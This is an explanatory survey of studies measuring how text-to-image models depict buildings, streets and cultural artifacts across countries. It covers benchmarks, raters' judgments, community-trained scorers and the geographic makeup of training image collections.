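In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied how much a user has to tell a model before it can draw something little known. Using Wikimedia's media archive, they collected 300 "cultural artifacts" from 64 countries, with 50 in each of six categories. The architecture category consists of bridges, fortifications, houses, monuments and religious buildings, and the others include food, art and famous people.

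Each artifact had four prompts. For the Yangpu Bridge in Shanghai, the shortest was "An image of Yangpu Bridge". The others added "a type of bridge", "from China" or both.

The researchers' main example is banku, a dish from Ghana. Given only the name, a model drew a bank. When the prompt added Ghana, it drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt also described banku as a type of dumpling, and the result looked like a generic dumpling rather than anything Ghanaian. The extra words specified what kind of thing to draw, but couldn't make up for the model's lack of information about how banku looks. Similarly, a longer prompt for an obscure fortress would probably produce a fortress, but not the right one.

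For buildings, the longer prompts usually made little difference. The researchers compared photographs with pictures generated from the name alone and from the best of the three longer prompts. Among the 50 buildings, only the last 10 to 15 in their ranking sometimes showed a large gap between the two. That gap may overstate the benefit, because the best of three attempts will often beat a single one by luck. Many buildings' names also include their type, so adding "a type of bridge" to "Yangpu Bridge" provides no new information. A similar addition to "banku" would, because the name doesn't indicate that it's a food.

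Rege and colleagues turned the idea into a measure that needs no photographs:

Δ = 0.5 + sim(name and category, category) − sim(name, category)

"Sim" is the cosine similarity between pictures generated from the two prompts. If a model has already learned that banku is a dumpling, its pictures for "banku" resemble its pictures for "dumpling", and mentioning dumplings in the prompt changes little. A higher Δ means that adding the category helped more, and presumably that the model had learned less about the item.

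The measure is weak for landmarks because it compares a bridge with the model's own typical bridge, so it can't be used to check whether the picture shows the Yangpu Bridge or another bridge. Across all six categories, Δ correlated only weakly (−0.16 to −0.21) with human ratings of how likely the object was to be found in the country, and for the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 the correlations were close to zero.

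Comparing generated pictures with real photographs worked better, at least for predicting how similar people thought they were. Three general-purpose image encoders with no training on cultural ratings reached correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, compared with 0.18 for CultDiff-S. The two tests used different pictures, and *CuRe* had three people rate each artifact, which averages out some of the noise. Still, the result raises doubts about whether the special training of CultDiff-S was worthwhile.

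The researchers hired three people by nationality to rate each artifact in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. As in the 27-country survey, the scores did not divide simply between the West and the rest. FLUX.1-dev's pictures of North American objects averaged 3.29 out of 5 on whether the object could be found in the country. Europe averaged 2.77, slightly less than Africa (2.83) and Asia (2.84). India had the highest average of all 64 countries, 3.91, possibly again because its raters were generous. The researchers give no separate country scores for buildings.

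Rege and colleagues counted how often each artifact's name appears in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and compared the counts with people's ratings of whether the picture showed the right thing. The correlation was 0.59 for food but only 0.10 for architecture, which complicates the usual explanation of these errors. They suspect the architecture correlation is low because many of the buildings had very low counts, which varied too little to explain the ratings. The count also includes only exact matches, so it would miss captions that spell a Persian or Arabic name differently. The result doesn't support the claim that training examples matter for buildings, but it doesn't rule it out either.

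### What people from the country notice

The raters also explained their scores in writing, and these explanations are often more useful than the scores. One picture was supposed to show the Golestan Palace in Tehran. An Iranian rater gave it a 2, objecting that the walls were exaggerated and that the pattern of the paving doesn't occur in Iranian architecture, a detail few outsiders would have noticed. Without the pavement, the rater wrote, it could be an Iranian mosque.

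A second Iranian gave the same picture a 5, because the windows, walls and ceramics resembled those of real Iranian palaces or mosques. Both raters described a building in a plausible Iranian style, though one cared more about the paving. Neither said it looked like the Golestan Palace. They were asked how likely the object was to be found in Iran, so a picture of a different Iranian palace could deserve full marks. The researchers asked separately how likely the picture was to show the named building.

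In another case of flattening, Egyptian raters had similar complaints about FLUX.1-dev's picture of Bayt al-Suhaymi, a historic house in Cairo. The picture showed many domes, some of them apparently made of trees. One rater said that a building normally has a single dome and that the picture looked more like a mosque than an ordinary building.

An AI judge was less reliable at this. Rege and colleagues put the same questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and found that it tended to miss details specific to a culture. For a picture of Takht-e Fulad, a historic cemetery in Isfahan, Iran, it described Egyptian features as accurate.

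People also contradicted each other. One Chinese rater gave a picture of the Yangpu Bridge a 1 because the main tower looked European. Another gave it a 5 and called it typical of modern Chinese bridges, with tall buildings on both banks. The average of 3 would suggest a mediocre picture, which neither rater thought it was. A picture of a monument in Slovenia also received a 1 and a 5, and the person who gave it the 5 added that it had little in common with the original.

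The researchers give several reasons why raters disagreed. Some people care about the general impression and others about details. Some write a criticism but give a high score, or the reverse, and a few seem to have misread the scale. The examples come from cases chosen for strong disagreement, so they don't show how common it was. *CuRe* reports an agreement figure only for a different task, in which people ranked four photographs by their likeness to the generated picture. Agreement on that task was about 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random rankings.

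### Raters inside and outside the region

Studies can also recruit raters from outside the country pictured. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) had one person in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia judge every picture. This avoids the main problem of CultDiff, because comparing the three regions' ratings of the same pictures would reveal whether one group is stricter.

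The researchers collected more than 65,000 annotations from 15 to 25 people per region. The pictures, some of them real photographs and others made by two image models of the time, showed six everyday subjects. The storefront was the only building among these subjects, but the raters also judged the background of every picture. They ticked all the regions where they thought a similar object or background could be found.

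The generated pictures had familiar faults. They often showed storefronts in Africa and Southeast Asia with rudimentary infrastructure and vivid colours. Backgrounds were rural for Africa and full of cobbled alleys for Europe, although the real photographs rarely showed such scenes.

Raters in different places often disagreed about whether such exaggerated scenes represented a region, and some raters reinforced stereotypes themselves. Some relied on what they knew, while others looked things up. A rater who searches the web for "street in Africa" may find the same clichés that the model learned from.

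Hall and colleagues recommend using raters from both inside and outside the region, telling them whether to apply a fixed definition or their own view, and not reducing their answers to a majority vote. Outsiders can show what a picture conveys to the rest of the world, but they can't replace locals in judging accuracy, as the paving of the Golestan Palace shows. The regions are also so broad that a person in Nairobi counts as a local for a shop in Dakar, on the other side of the continent.

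### Letting communities decide what to judge

Researchers wrote the questions in all these surveys. Kiden and colleagues originally planned a similar general test, a checklist of cultural elements. In early 2025 they presented it to 34 people from many countries in three online workshops. They dropped the plan after participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test.

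The participants wanted the communities to judge the pictures. "They are the ones who know their heritage," said one. They suggested that developers hire historians, anthropologists and local artists, and consult communities before and after building a model. Some worried that companies would just collect more cultural data and give the communities no control over it. Another proposal was that a model should indicate when it has too little information about a culture, instead of drawing something similar. Several people found pictures "off" but could not say why, and such reactions are hard to record on a checklist.

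The researchers then tried a method based on these discussions. People from eight countries judged 312 pictures from Gemini, with three or four people per country, including one member of the research team. They wrote down what they expected before seeing the pictures, then rated the pictures and discussed the results as a group.

Several complaints were about buildings. Ugandans got grass-thatched huts and rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one remarked that a house needn't be a thatched hut in 2025. The huts also didn't match the rest of the pictures. Mexicans considered the architecture the least accurate part of their pictures, because it was Spanish colonial in a town where that style didn't belong. The Pakistani group noticed a complete lack of contemporary architecture, the same complaint Qadri and colleagues had heard two years earlier about older models.

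The discussions also explained some otherwise puzzling scores. The Swiss group found all its pictures stereotyped but none demeaning, because they showed the idealised country that Switzerland advertises to tourists. The Ugandan group called 60% of its pictures demeaning and feared they would keep tourists away. A survey that counted only stereotypes would have rated Switzerland's pictures worse than Uganda's.

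Agreement within the groups varied widely. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but also accounts for how far apart two scores are. The averages ranged from 0.53 for Pakistan to −0.06 for Nigeria, with Ireland at 0.42 and South Korea at 0.01. The Pakistani and Irish groups consisted of women of similar age. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning, while two men did not.

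High agreement may therefore show only that the raters resemble each other. Sharing a nationality doesn't guarantee the right knowledge either. The French-speaking Swiss didn't notice that some clothes were Bavarian, and only the group's German-speaking member objected. Raters could miss similar errors in regional building styles.

With so few people, the percentages for individual countries are unreliable. Gemini also tended to return very similar pictures for similar prompts, even to different users, perhaps because it reused earlier results. The three pictures per prompt may therefore show less of the model's range than three independent ones would. The method is better for identifying what is wrong and why it matters than for comparing countries or models.

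### Training a model to judge for a community

Discussion groups can't review thousands of pictures. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to train an automatic judge for each of three communities: blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. The paper concerns disability rather than places, but its method could be applied to a town or a building tradition.

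First, an organisation from the community chooses 400 real photographs that show its members as they want to be seen, and describes what matters in each. The researchers turn 100 of the descriptions into prompts and give each prompt to three image models, which produces 300 pictures. A leader chosen by the community rates each picture from 1 to 5. The researchers then use these ratings and LoRA to fine-tune Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small model that reads both text and images. The fine-tuned model, called a "community scorer", takes a picture and its prompt and returns a score.

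For the test, the researchers wrote 40 new, simpler prompts per community, and the same leaders rated the resulting pictures. The table gives Kendall's tau, another correlation between rankings. LLaVAScore, the strongest of the existing measures, uses a language model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Measure | Blind people, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
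|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The scorers clearly improved on the untrained Phi-4 after training on only a few hundred ratings. Their advantage over LLaVAScore is consistent but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When used as filters, the scorers let through 20% to 50% of the pictures that the leaders considered bad, compared with at least 95% for the untrained model. They also rejected 10% to 31% of the good ones. The researchers had removed the most offensive pictures by hand before anyone rated them, so the scorers' performance on those is unknown.

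Using a single rater rules out disagreement between raters, and the researchers justify it by the leaders' authority. The leader in the Kenyan organisation for blind people, for example, had held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 others over three months, which is a better mandate than three raters recruited on Prolific would have. But one person isn't perfectly consistent. When this leader rated some of the pictures again six months later, the agreement with the first round was 0.54 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. The scorer's agreement with the leader was 0.24 on the same scale, so the scorer could improve, but 1 isn't a realistic target.

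For places, the harder problem is that these scorers measure preference. The Kenyan leader would rate a respectful classroom scene highly even if the Braille device in it was slightly wrong. That is reasonable when the aim is dignity, but a landmark with the wrong tower is an error. Residents might also prefer a flattering picture to an accurate one. The Swiss participants didn't mind an idealised Switzerland, and a scorer trained on such preferences could reward alpine villages and mark down the apartment blocks where many Swiss people live. Photographs would still be needed to check that the buildings are accurate, while the community could decide which buildings and streets should represent it.

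## Street scenes in 25 cities compared with photographs

Most city streets aren't famous, so a model can't draw them from a well-known silhouette, as it might a landmark. Because few residents know enough of these streets to judge hundreds of pictures, Tan used photographs instead of raters. GeoFidelity-Bench compares generated pictures of 112 street blocks in 25 cities on six continents with photographs that people took on the same blocks.

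### How the test works

A "block" here is a stretch of a named road at least 500 metres long. Tan used OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, to find roads within 6 kilometres of each city's centre. The photographs come from Mapillary, where people share street-level pictures taken with phones, dashboard cameras and bicycle-mounted cameras. Software removed night, panoramic, indoor and blurred pictures, and a manual check removed those that showed the wrong road or a blocked view. This left 7,433 photographs. Some belong to more than one block, so counting them once for each block gives a total of 7,563, or about 68 per block.

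Six openly available models then generated pictures of each block: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.1-schnell, PixArt-Σ and Hunyuan-DiT. The shortest prompt gave only the city and country, as in "taken in Tokyo, Japan". A longer one added the street and neighbourhood, and the longest also included the block's latitude and longitude. All three prompts specified a realistic street view in daylight, and each model made four pictures per prompt.

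Tan scored each set of four pictures by averaging their DINOv2 embeddings and measuring the cosine similarity between this average and the average for the photographs of the right block. Tan then compared the set with four other blocks in the same way. Two were in the same city, one the nearest block in the collection and the other in a different neighbourhood. The other two were in other cities, one of which had to have traffic on the same side of the road. A set succeeds if the right block is the most similar of the five, which would happen about 20% of the time by guessing.

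The competition matters because any two pictures of a road with buildings on both sides are somewhat alike, so a similarity of, say, 0.5 means little by itself. Tan also tested real photographs of each block that weren't in the reference collection. If these had failed too, it would have meant that the blocks looked too similar to tell apart.

### The right city and the wrong street

| | Real photographs | Generated pictures |
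|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the right block | 0.734 | 0.451 |
| Similarity to the nearest other block in the city | 0.557 | 0.449 |
| Right block ranked first | 85.5% | 39.9% |

The photographs were much more similar to their own block than to the nearest alternative, so the blocks look different from each other. For generated pictures, the difference in similarity was 0.002.

That near-tie is a slightly unfair measure of the models, because the similarities are averaged over all three prompts, and a prompt that names only the city doesn't indicate which block to draw. An earlier version of the study, with 109 blocks and almost the same overall results, reports each prompt separately. Even when the prompt named the street and neighbourhood, the pictures were only 0.006 more similar to the right block than to the nearest other one, and the margin of error included zero.

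The success rate of 39.9% is twice the rate for guessing, but most of it comes from recognising the city. Three of the five candidate blocks are in the right city, so a model that always drew the right city and matched one of those three blocks at random would succeed 33% of the time. In the earlier version, prompts with only the city and country had a similar success rate of 35.2%.

Tan also tested photographs of a different street in the same country, which must usually have meant the same city, since the 25 cities lie in 23 countries. Their similarity to the right block was 0.710, higher than that of any model's pictures. Part of this advantage is just that photographs resemble other photographs, with similar cameras, lighting and viewpoints. In the earlier version, these photographs led to the right block only 26% of the time, less often than the generated pictures did.

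Photographs from a random city are a more useful comparison. In the earlier version, their similarity to the right block was 0.333, compared with 0.502 for generated pictures from prompts with street and neighbourhood names. This is the study's best evidence that the models have learned something about these cities, because the generated pictures scored higher even though not being photographs put them at a disadvantage.

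The six models differed little. When they were given street and neighbourhood names, the right block ranked first 38% to 43% of the time, and each model's pictures were on average closer to the most similar wrong block than to the right one. Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, had the highest similarity. Newer models weren't consistently better, although Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gained the most from the added names.

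### Wrong names and coordinates

The results by prompt, again from the earlier version, show a small gain from adding the street and neighbourhood:

| Information in the prompt | Right block ranked first | Similarity to the right block |
|---|---|---|
| City and country | 35.2% | 0.466 |
| Street and neighbourhood added | 40.7% | 0.502 |
| Coordinates added as well | 39.8% | 0.506 |

A longer and more specific prompt might improve a model's picture even if its training data didn't include the street. To check this, Tan replaced the street name, the neighbourhood name or both with others from the same city. Adding the correct names had raised the similarity by 0.036, and replacing both with wrong ones lowered it by only 0.012. Tan concludes that correct names account for only a minority of the gain, which by these figures is about a third.

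In the rankings, however, using two wrong names reduced the success rate by 5.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.5 points gained by adding the correct names. A plausible explanation is that any local street name makes the model draw an ordinary street instead of a postcard view. That would make the picture more similar to every block in the city, but only the correct names would bring it closer to the right one. The models seem to have learned a little about these streets or their surroundings, but not enough to draw them recognisably. The neighbourhood name was more useful than the street name, as replacing it alone reduced the success rate by 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the street name.

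These differences are small, and the images for the three prompts started from different random noise, so chance may account for some of them. A cleaner experiment would reuse the same noise and change only the words of the prompt.

Adding coordinates to the prompt made no clear difference. This is a weak test of whether coordinates can help, because the text encoder treats them as ordinary text and captions rarely contain a latitude. In *GPS as a Control Signal for Image Generation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Stable Diffusion coordinates as a separate numerical input and fine-tuned it on about 500,000 located photographs of Manhattan. They did the same with 315,000 photographs of Paris. The pictures then varied with the neighbourhood.

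### Why the CLIP score doesn't notice

The CLIP score was practically useless for predicting which sets of pictures would match their blocks. Its AUROC was 0.508, meaning that a set that matched had a 50.8% chance of a higher CLIP score than one that didn't.

Nearly any tidy daytime picture of a street with a few Japanese signs fits a prompt for a street in Tokyo. Only the street's name distinguishes the requested block from the next one, and CLIP can connect that name to the street's appearance only if its training data included enough captioned pictures of the street, which it probably didn't for most ordinary streets. A developer who used CLIP scores to choose the best of ten pictures might get one that fits the prompt better, but it would be no more likely to resemble the actual street.

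### Plants, signs and kerbs

The generated pictures often had roughly the right vegetation, building density and signs for the city. The errors tended to be in the kerbs, lane markings, shopfronts, spacing of facades and position of poles. These features stay the same from one photograph of a block to the next, and a resident would recognise the street by them, but someone who has never been there wouldn't notice the errors. Tan bases these observations on looking at examples and doesn't count how often each error occurred.

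One measurement in the earlier version suggests that even the general composition of the generated pictures was off, more so than in photographs from a random city. Software calculated how much of each picture was road, pavement, buildings, vehicles, vegetation, sky, poles and signs, and compared the results with the photographs of the block. The distance was 0.284 for other photographs of the same block, 0.369 for photographs from a random city, and 0.397 for generated pictures with street and neighbourhood names. The viewpoint may be part of the reason, since photographs from a dashboard camera show a lot of road. Four pictures are also very few for such a measure, and Tan treats it only as a diagnostic.

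It's also unclear whether people would agree with the automatic measures. The earlier version included a small trial in which one person chose which of two pictures looked more like a block. In 45 of the 70 comparisons between models, the person judged the two pictures about the same. The correlations between the person's choices and the automatic measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.13, and none was statistically significant. One rater isn't enough to settle the question, and the current version has no human ratings.

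All six models date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them old for image generators. Some newer systems can also use information from outside their training. Google Cloud describes Nano Banana 2 as "powered by real-time information and images", which might allow it to find photographs of a street before drawing one. Tan's results don't measure how well that works. The same test would still be useful for such a system, because it could find the right photograph and still draw the kerbs wrong.

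### Do non-Western cities fare worse?

The published results of GeoFidelity-Bench can't show whether some cities are depicted more accurately than others, because Tan gives no similarity or success rate for individual cities. The appendix reports only that street and neighbourhood names helped in 21 of the 25 cities and coordinates in 14. Fourteen out of 25 is about what one would expect if coordinates made no difference.

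An average over 25 cities could hide large differences between them. The overall figures might be the same even if the models drew New York well and an African city badly. The public data include a score for every block, so anyone could compare the cities, but the results would be shaky. Tokyo supplies 12.0% of the photographs and New York 10.1%, while some cities have only one block. It's also unclear how a block was compared with others in its city when the collection has only one. A fair comparison between cities would have to allow for how distinctive each city's streets are, since the right block is easier to pick out when streets vary than when they have long rows of similar buildings.

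The heavily photographed cities don't explain the gain from adding names. When every city counted equally in the earlier version, similarity rose slightly more, by 0.043 instead of 0.036.

The uneven coverage within cities is harder to correct. Mapillary has few photographs of informal settlements and outskirts, and Tan searched only near the centre of each city. A model could draw a large city's business district fairly well but fail completely at the districts where most residents live, and this benchmark would probably not detect the failure.

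An older study, *Place identity* (Jang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), does report scores for individual cities. The researchers used DALL·E 2 to generate 20 pictures of the "place identity of streetscapes" in each of 64 cities, and compared them with the top 30 results from Google's image search. Thirty people then rated how similar one generated picture was to one search result for each city, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.4. Chicago (4.97), Madrid (4.87) and Montreal (4.27) scored highest, and Seoul (2.37), Auckland and Kobe (both 2.47) lowest.

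The scores are weak evidence for a Western advantage, even though the top three cities are all Western and two of the bottom three are Asian. Each city's score depends on a single pair of pictures, and Auckland is as Western as Chicago by most definitions. The search results are also an odd standard, because the researchers searched for the city's name alone, which tends to bring up skylines and landmarks, while the prompt asked about streets. For some cities, many of the search results were night scenes, whereas DALL·E 2 mostly drew daytime. The automatic similarity measure agreed only weakly with the raters (correlation 0.23).

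Some of the pictures could have shown almost any city. Jang and colleagues give examples from New York, Tokyo, Seoul, London, Sydney and Melbourne, four of them Western. The Sydney pictures had neither the harbour nor the Opera House, and one had a street sign that read "Hork Str Sox". The same model also made recognisable pictures of New York, with the fire escapes and old apartment buildings of Manhattan.

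The researchers also compared the cities' generated pictures with each other. Pictures of European and American cities were similar, with Amsterdam and Brussels the closest pair. Pictures of cities in Asia, the Middle East and Africa mostly differed from each other, except those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Jang and colleagues interpret this pattern as "placelessness", a lack of local character, and connect it to the copying of Western designs in fast-growing non-Western cities. The results don't support this interpretation well. Kyoto, Cairo and Lagos have little in common, so accurate pictures of them should differ. The four cities whose pictures stood out most clearly from all the others were Kyoto, Abu Dhabi, Cairo and Johannesburg, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of local character. Standing out doesn't prove that the pictures were accurate, though, because stereotyped pictures of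 Cairo would also be easy to tell apart from pictures of other cities.

### The same flattening in the United States

The experiment by Beneduce and colleagues with American states and capitals tests whether flattening affects only non-Western places, since the United States is probably the country best covered in these models' training data. If only non-Western places were flattened, a model should draw the United States in all its variety.

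The researchers used a single prompt, "A photorealistic high-resolution street-view photo of", followed by a state, a capital or "USA". Both models' pictures reflected a good deal about individual states. Besides the desert states, FLUX.1-schnell grouped Alaska, Colorado, Idaho, Montana, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming, which share mountains, conifers and open roads. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large grouped Utah with the Dakotas and Wyoming instead of with the desert states. Both models grouped the capitals partly by size, putting Atlanta, Austin, Indianapolis and Oklahoma City together.

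Little of this variety appeared when the prompt was just "USA". These are the states whose pictures were closest to the national ones and furthest from them, by Fréchet distance:

| | FLUX.1-schnell | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | New Jersey (332) | Illinois (414) |
| | Michigan (404) | Minnesota (796) |
| | Illinois (414) | New York (829) |
| Furthest | Florida (1,989) | Nevada (3,132) and Hawaii (3,140) |
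| | Alaska (2,143) | North Dakota (3,207) |
| | Hawaii (2,595) | Arizona (3,353) |

The national picture is only partly the metropolitan stereotype that Beneduce and colleagues call it. California has the largest population of any state and several of the country's biggest cities, yet it ranks 46th out of 50 for closeness to the national picture in FLUX.1-schnell and 33rd in Stable Diffusion. Phoenix, one of the largest American cities, is in the further half of the capitals for both models. The default looks more like a city street in the Midwest or the East, and palm trees or desert seem to make even an urban place less similar to it. Names also complicate the ranking. Saint Paul, part of a large metropolitan area in Minnesota, ranks 49th among the capitals in FLUX.1-schnell, which put it in a group of its own.

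The distances also don't directly measure variety. Even a perfectly balanced set of American street views would differ a lot from pictures of Hawaii, because most of the country doesn't look like Hawaii. The researchers don't separately report how much the 150 "USA" pictures varied among themselves. They also didn't compare any of the pictures with photographs, so the groups show that the models associate consistent scenery with each state, but not that the scenery is accurate.

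Even with these reservations, the results suggest that AI-generated pictures flatten Western places too. The errors with small state capitals show that pictures of Western places can also include foreign architecture.

This experiment can't show whether non-Western countries are flattened more, because it included none. *GeoDiv*, the comparison of 16 countries described earlier, does allow a rough answer. An AI model answered multiple-choice questions about each picture, such as what kind of road it showed, and the researchers measured how evenly the answers were spread:

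D = (eᴴ − 1) / (n − 1)

H is the entropy of the answers and n is the number of possible answers. Entropy is zero if all the answers are the same and rises as they become more evenly spread. D is therefore 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. With two possible answers, a split of 77% to 23% gives a D of 0.71.

By this measure, the generated pictures were less varied than real ones. Across the four models, they averaged 0.44 for the appearance of the main object and 0.31 for the background, while a collection of photographs from many countries scored 0.60 and 0.42. When the researchers also included how wealthy and well maintained everything looked, pictures of Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and India were among the least varied, and those of Egypt, Colombia, Turkey and Spain were among the most. Pictures of richer countries tended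 to be less varied, but the correlation between variety and income per head was weak (−0.28).

These averages cover ten subjects, from houses to dogs, so they can hide a lack of variety in buildings. Egypt ranked as the most varied country even though one model drew nearly all Egyptian houses as stone. The averages also don't measure what the repeated pictures show. When the four models drew a car in Nigeria, 77% of the pictures had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved road.

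## Where the training images come from

A popular explanation for why image models give Nigeria dirt roads and default to American houses is that they were trained on too few pictures of most countries. This is hard to check because the training collections hold up to several billion pictures from the web, and few have reliable location data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used captions to estimate which countries the pictures came from.

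They studied three collections with English captions: the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION-5B), DataComp1B and the much smaller CC12M. They took up to a million image-caption pairs from each collection for each of 20 common subjects, including houses, apartments, hotels, shops and roads.

### Locating a picture by its caption

One caption in the study is "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, first picks out the place name, "Ntinda". Software then finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a directory of places and their countries. The model uses the full caption and these matches to predict a country, which should be Uganda, since Ntinda is part of Kampala. The caption's wording helps resolve ambiguous names like "Cambridge", which could be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo", which could be a city or an animal.

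Finally, a classifier discards the pair if the subject isn't visible in the picture, because a caption about a house may come with a portrait of the people who live there. To train the classifier, the researchers had three people label each of about 600 pictures per subject. Its F1 score, which falls both when it misses a subject and when it detects one that isn't there, averaged 0.88 out of 1.

The researchers tested the country predictions on 5,000 real captions they had labelled by hand. About 91% of the countries the method named were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have. The results were similar (95% and 91%) for 1,665 Wikipedia sentences mentioning cities in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana, Yemen and Tuvalu. The low counts for poor countries are therefore probably not due to Gemini failing to recognise their towns.

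The gazetteer seems to contribute less than expected, since Gemini scored the same on the Wikipedia sentences without it. It clearly helped on a third test, but the researchers made that test by inserting place names from GeoNames into captions, which favours a method that looks places up in GeoNames.

The main weakness is that most captions name no place (55% in Re-LAION and 58% in both DataComp1B and CC12M). The share varied by subject. In Re-LAION, it was 37% for houses and 83% for kitchens. The researchers couldn't work out the missing places from the pictures, because GeoCLIP, a program that guesses where a photograph was taken, named the right country for only 40% of the houses in a test set.

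Captions that name no place could matter a lot for the default picture, because a model presumably learns what a plain "house" looks like mainly from them. One of the researchers' examples is "Exterior house colors with brown roof 04". The spelling suggests an American website, but the method can't assign the picture to a country. If many unlocated captions are like this one, the study's figures understate how American the collections are.

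### Nearly half from three countries

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the located samples across the three collections. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries made up 77% of the located captions. Shares were similar in the other two collections, and 12 of the top 15 countries were the same in all three. Re-LAION and DataComp1B both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so their similarity is expected. CC12M's similarity to them is more informative because it comes from Google's own crawl.

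The shares for buildings and roads differ from the average. These are the percentages for Re-LAION:

| | All 20 subjects | Houses | Apartments | Hotels | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 22.0 | 47.4 | 32.1 | 27.4 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 60.8 | 27.5 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
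| South America | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In a collection of a million pictures of houses with known locations, Africa's 2.8% share of house pictures would give its 54 countries an average of about 520 each, compared with about 700 at its overall share of 3.8%. South America's 12 countries would average about 420 each, and the 15 best-covered countries about 60,000 each.

Europe's large share of houses is probably due to property advertisements, many of them British. Another of the researchers' examples is "Thumbnail 4 bed detached house for sale in Southfields, Rochester". Europe's share makes the American default house harder to explain. In the 27-country survey, Americans and Canadians rated DALL·E 2's default houses far higher than other participants did, yet among the Re-LAION houses that could be located, nearly three times as many are European as North American. The captions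 that couldn't be located may shift the total towards America. DALL·E 2's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published, may also have contained fewer British property advertisements.

Some imbalance is reasonable, since India has more houses than Iceland. The researchers therefore compared each country's share of the house pictures with its share of the world's households. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its share of households, and overrepresented if it was at least one and a half times as large. By this standard, 47.5% of countries were underrepresented in Re-LAION's house pictures and 14.5% were overrepresented. When the researchers compared road pictures with the length of each country's road network, the figures were 23.9% and 38.0%. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were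 often underrepresented. Because every country has equal weight in these percentages, they don't show how many people live in the underrepresented ones.

### Captions in other languages

The researchers also examined Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions from the multilingual part of Re-LAION, with up to 100,000 per subject. They translated the captions into English by machine before locating them, which may have garbled some place names. The table shows each continent's percentage of the located captions:

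| | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Captions in a given language mostly describe places where people speak it, so a developer who keeps only English captions throws away many pictures of South America and Asia. These four languages make no difference for Africa, where none of them is widely spoken. The study didn't include Arabic, French, Swahili or Amharic.

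The Hindi figures are the least certain because only five of the 20 subjects met the minimum of 1,000 Hindi captions for inclusion: houses, apartments, hotels, bedrooms and roads.

### What a mention is worth

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) got a different ranking by searching the captions of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, for country names. China came first with 1.78 million images, followed by France (1.71 million), the United States (1.67 million) and India (1.59 million). The United Kingdom was eleventh with 0.66 million.

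The collections differ, but the counting rules are probably the main reason for the gap. Girrbach and colleagues counted only country names, their common synonyms and the matching adjectives. Under this rule, the house in Rochester counts for no country, and "French doors" count for France even if they are in Ohio. American and British sellers rarely need to name their own country, whereas "China" may appear in a caption because a factory there made the product. People appear in 23% of the "China" images, compared with 36% of those for the United States. The audit was about people, so it doesn't report how many images show a Chinese building or street.

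The country-name count may be closer to what a model can draw on for a prompt such as "a house in China", even though it includes many irrelevant pictures. The result depends on what the model has learned about the word "China". Captions that mention only Suzhou help if the text encoder connects Suzhou with China, and such a connection is less certain for small towns.

Captions also mention things that the picture doesn't show. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), the study that defined the imitation threshold, found that when a caption named a particular person or artist, on average only about 60% of the pictures showed that person or the artist's style. Udandarao and colleagues therefore counted a concept only when it appeared in both the caption and the picture, and the classifier in the caption study serves the same purpose. But confirming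 that a house is visible doesn't establish whether it is typical of the country, or even in it. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that web pictures of African countries often reflect a Western perspective. For example, a thousand photographs from safari lodges would raise Kenya's count without teaching a model much about Kenyan houses.

Verma and colleagues put the imitation threshold at between 200 and 600 images for faces and art styles in early versions of Stable Diffusion. A country's houses vary more than pictures of one face, so a model would probably need many more examples to learn their range. This makes it hard to compare the threshold directly with the estimate of 520 houses per African country. However, the 520 is based on a hypothetical million pictures, and the full collections may contain more.

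### More pictures without more variety

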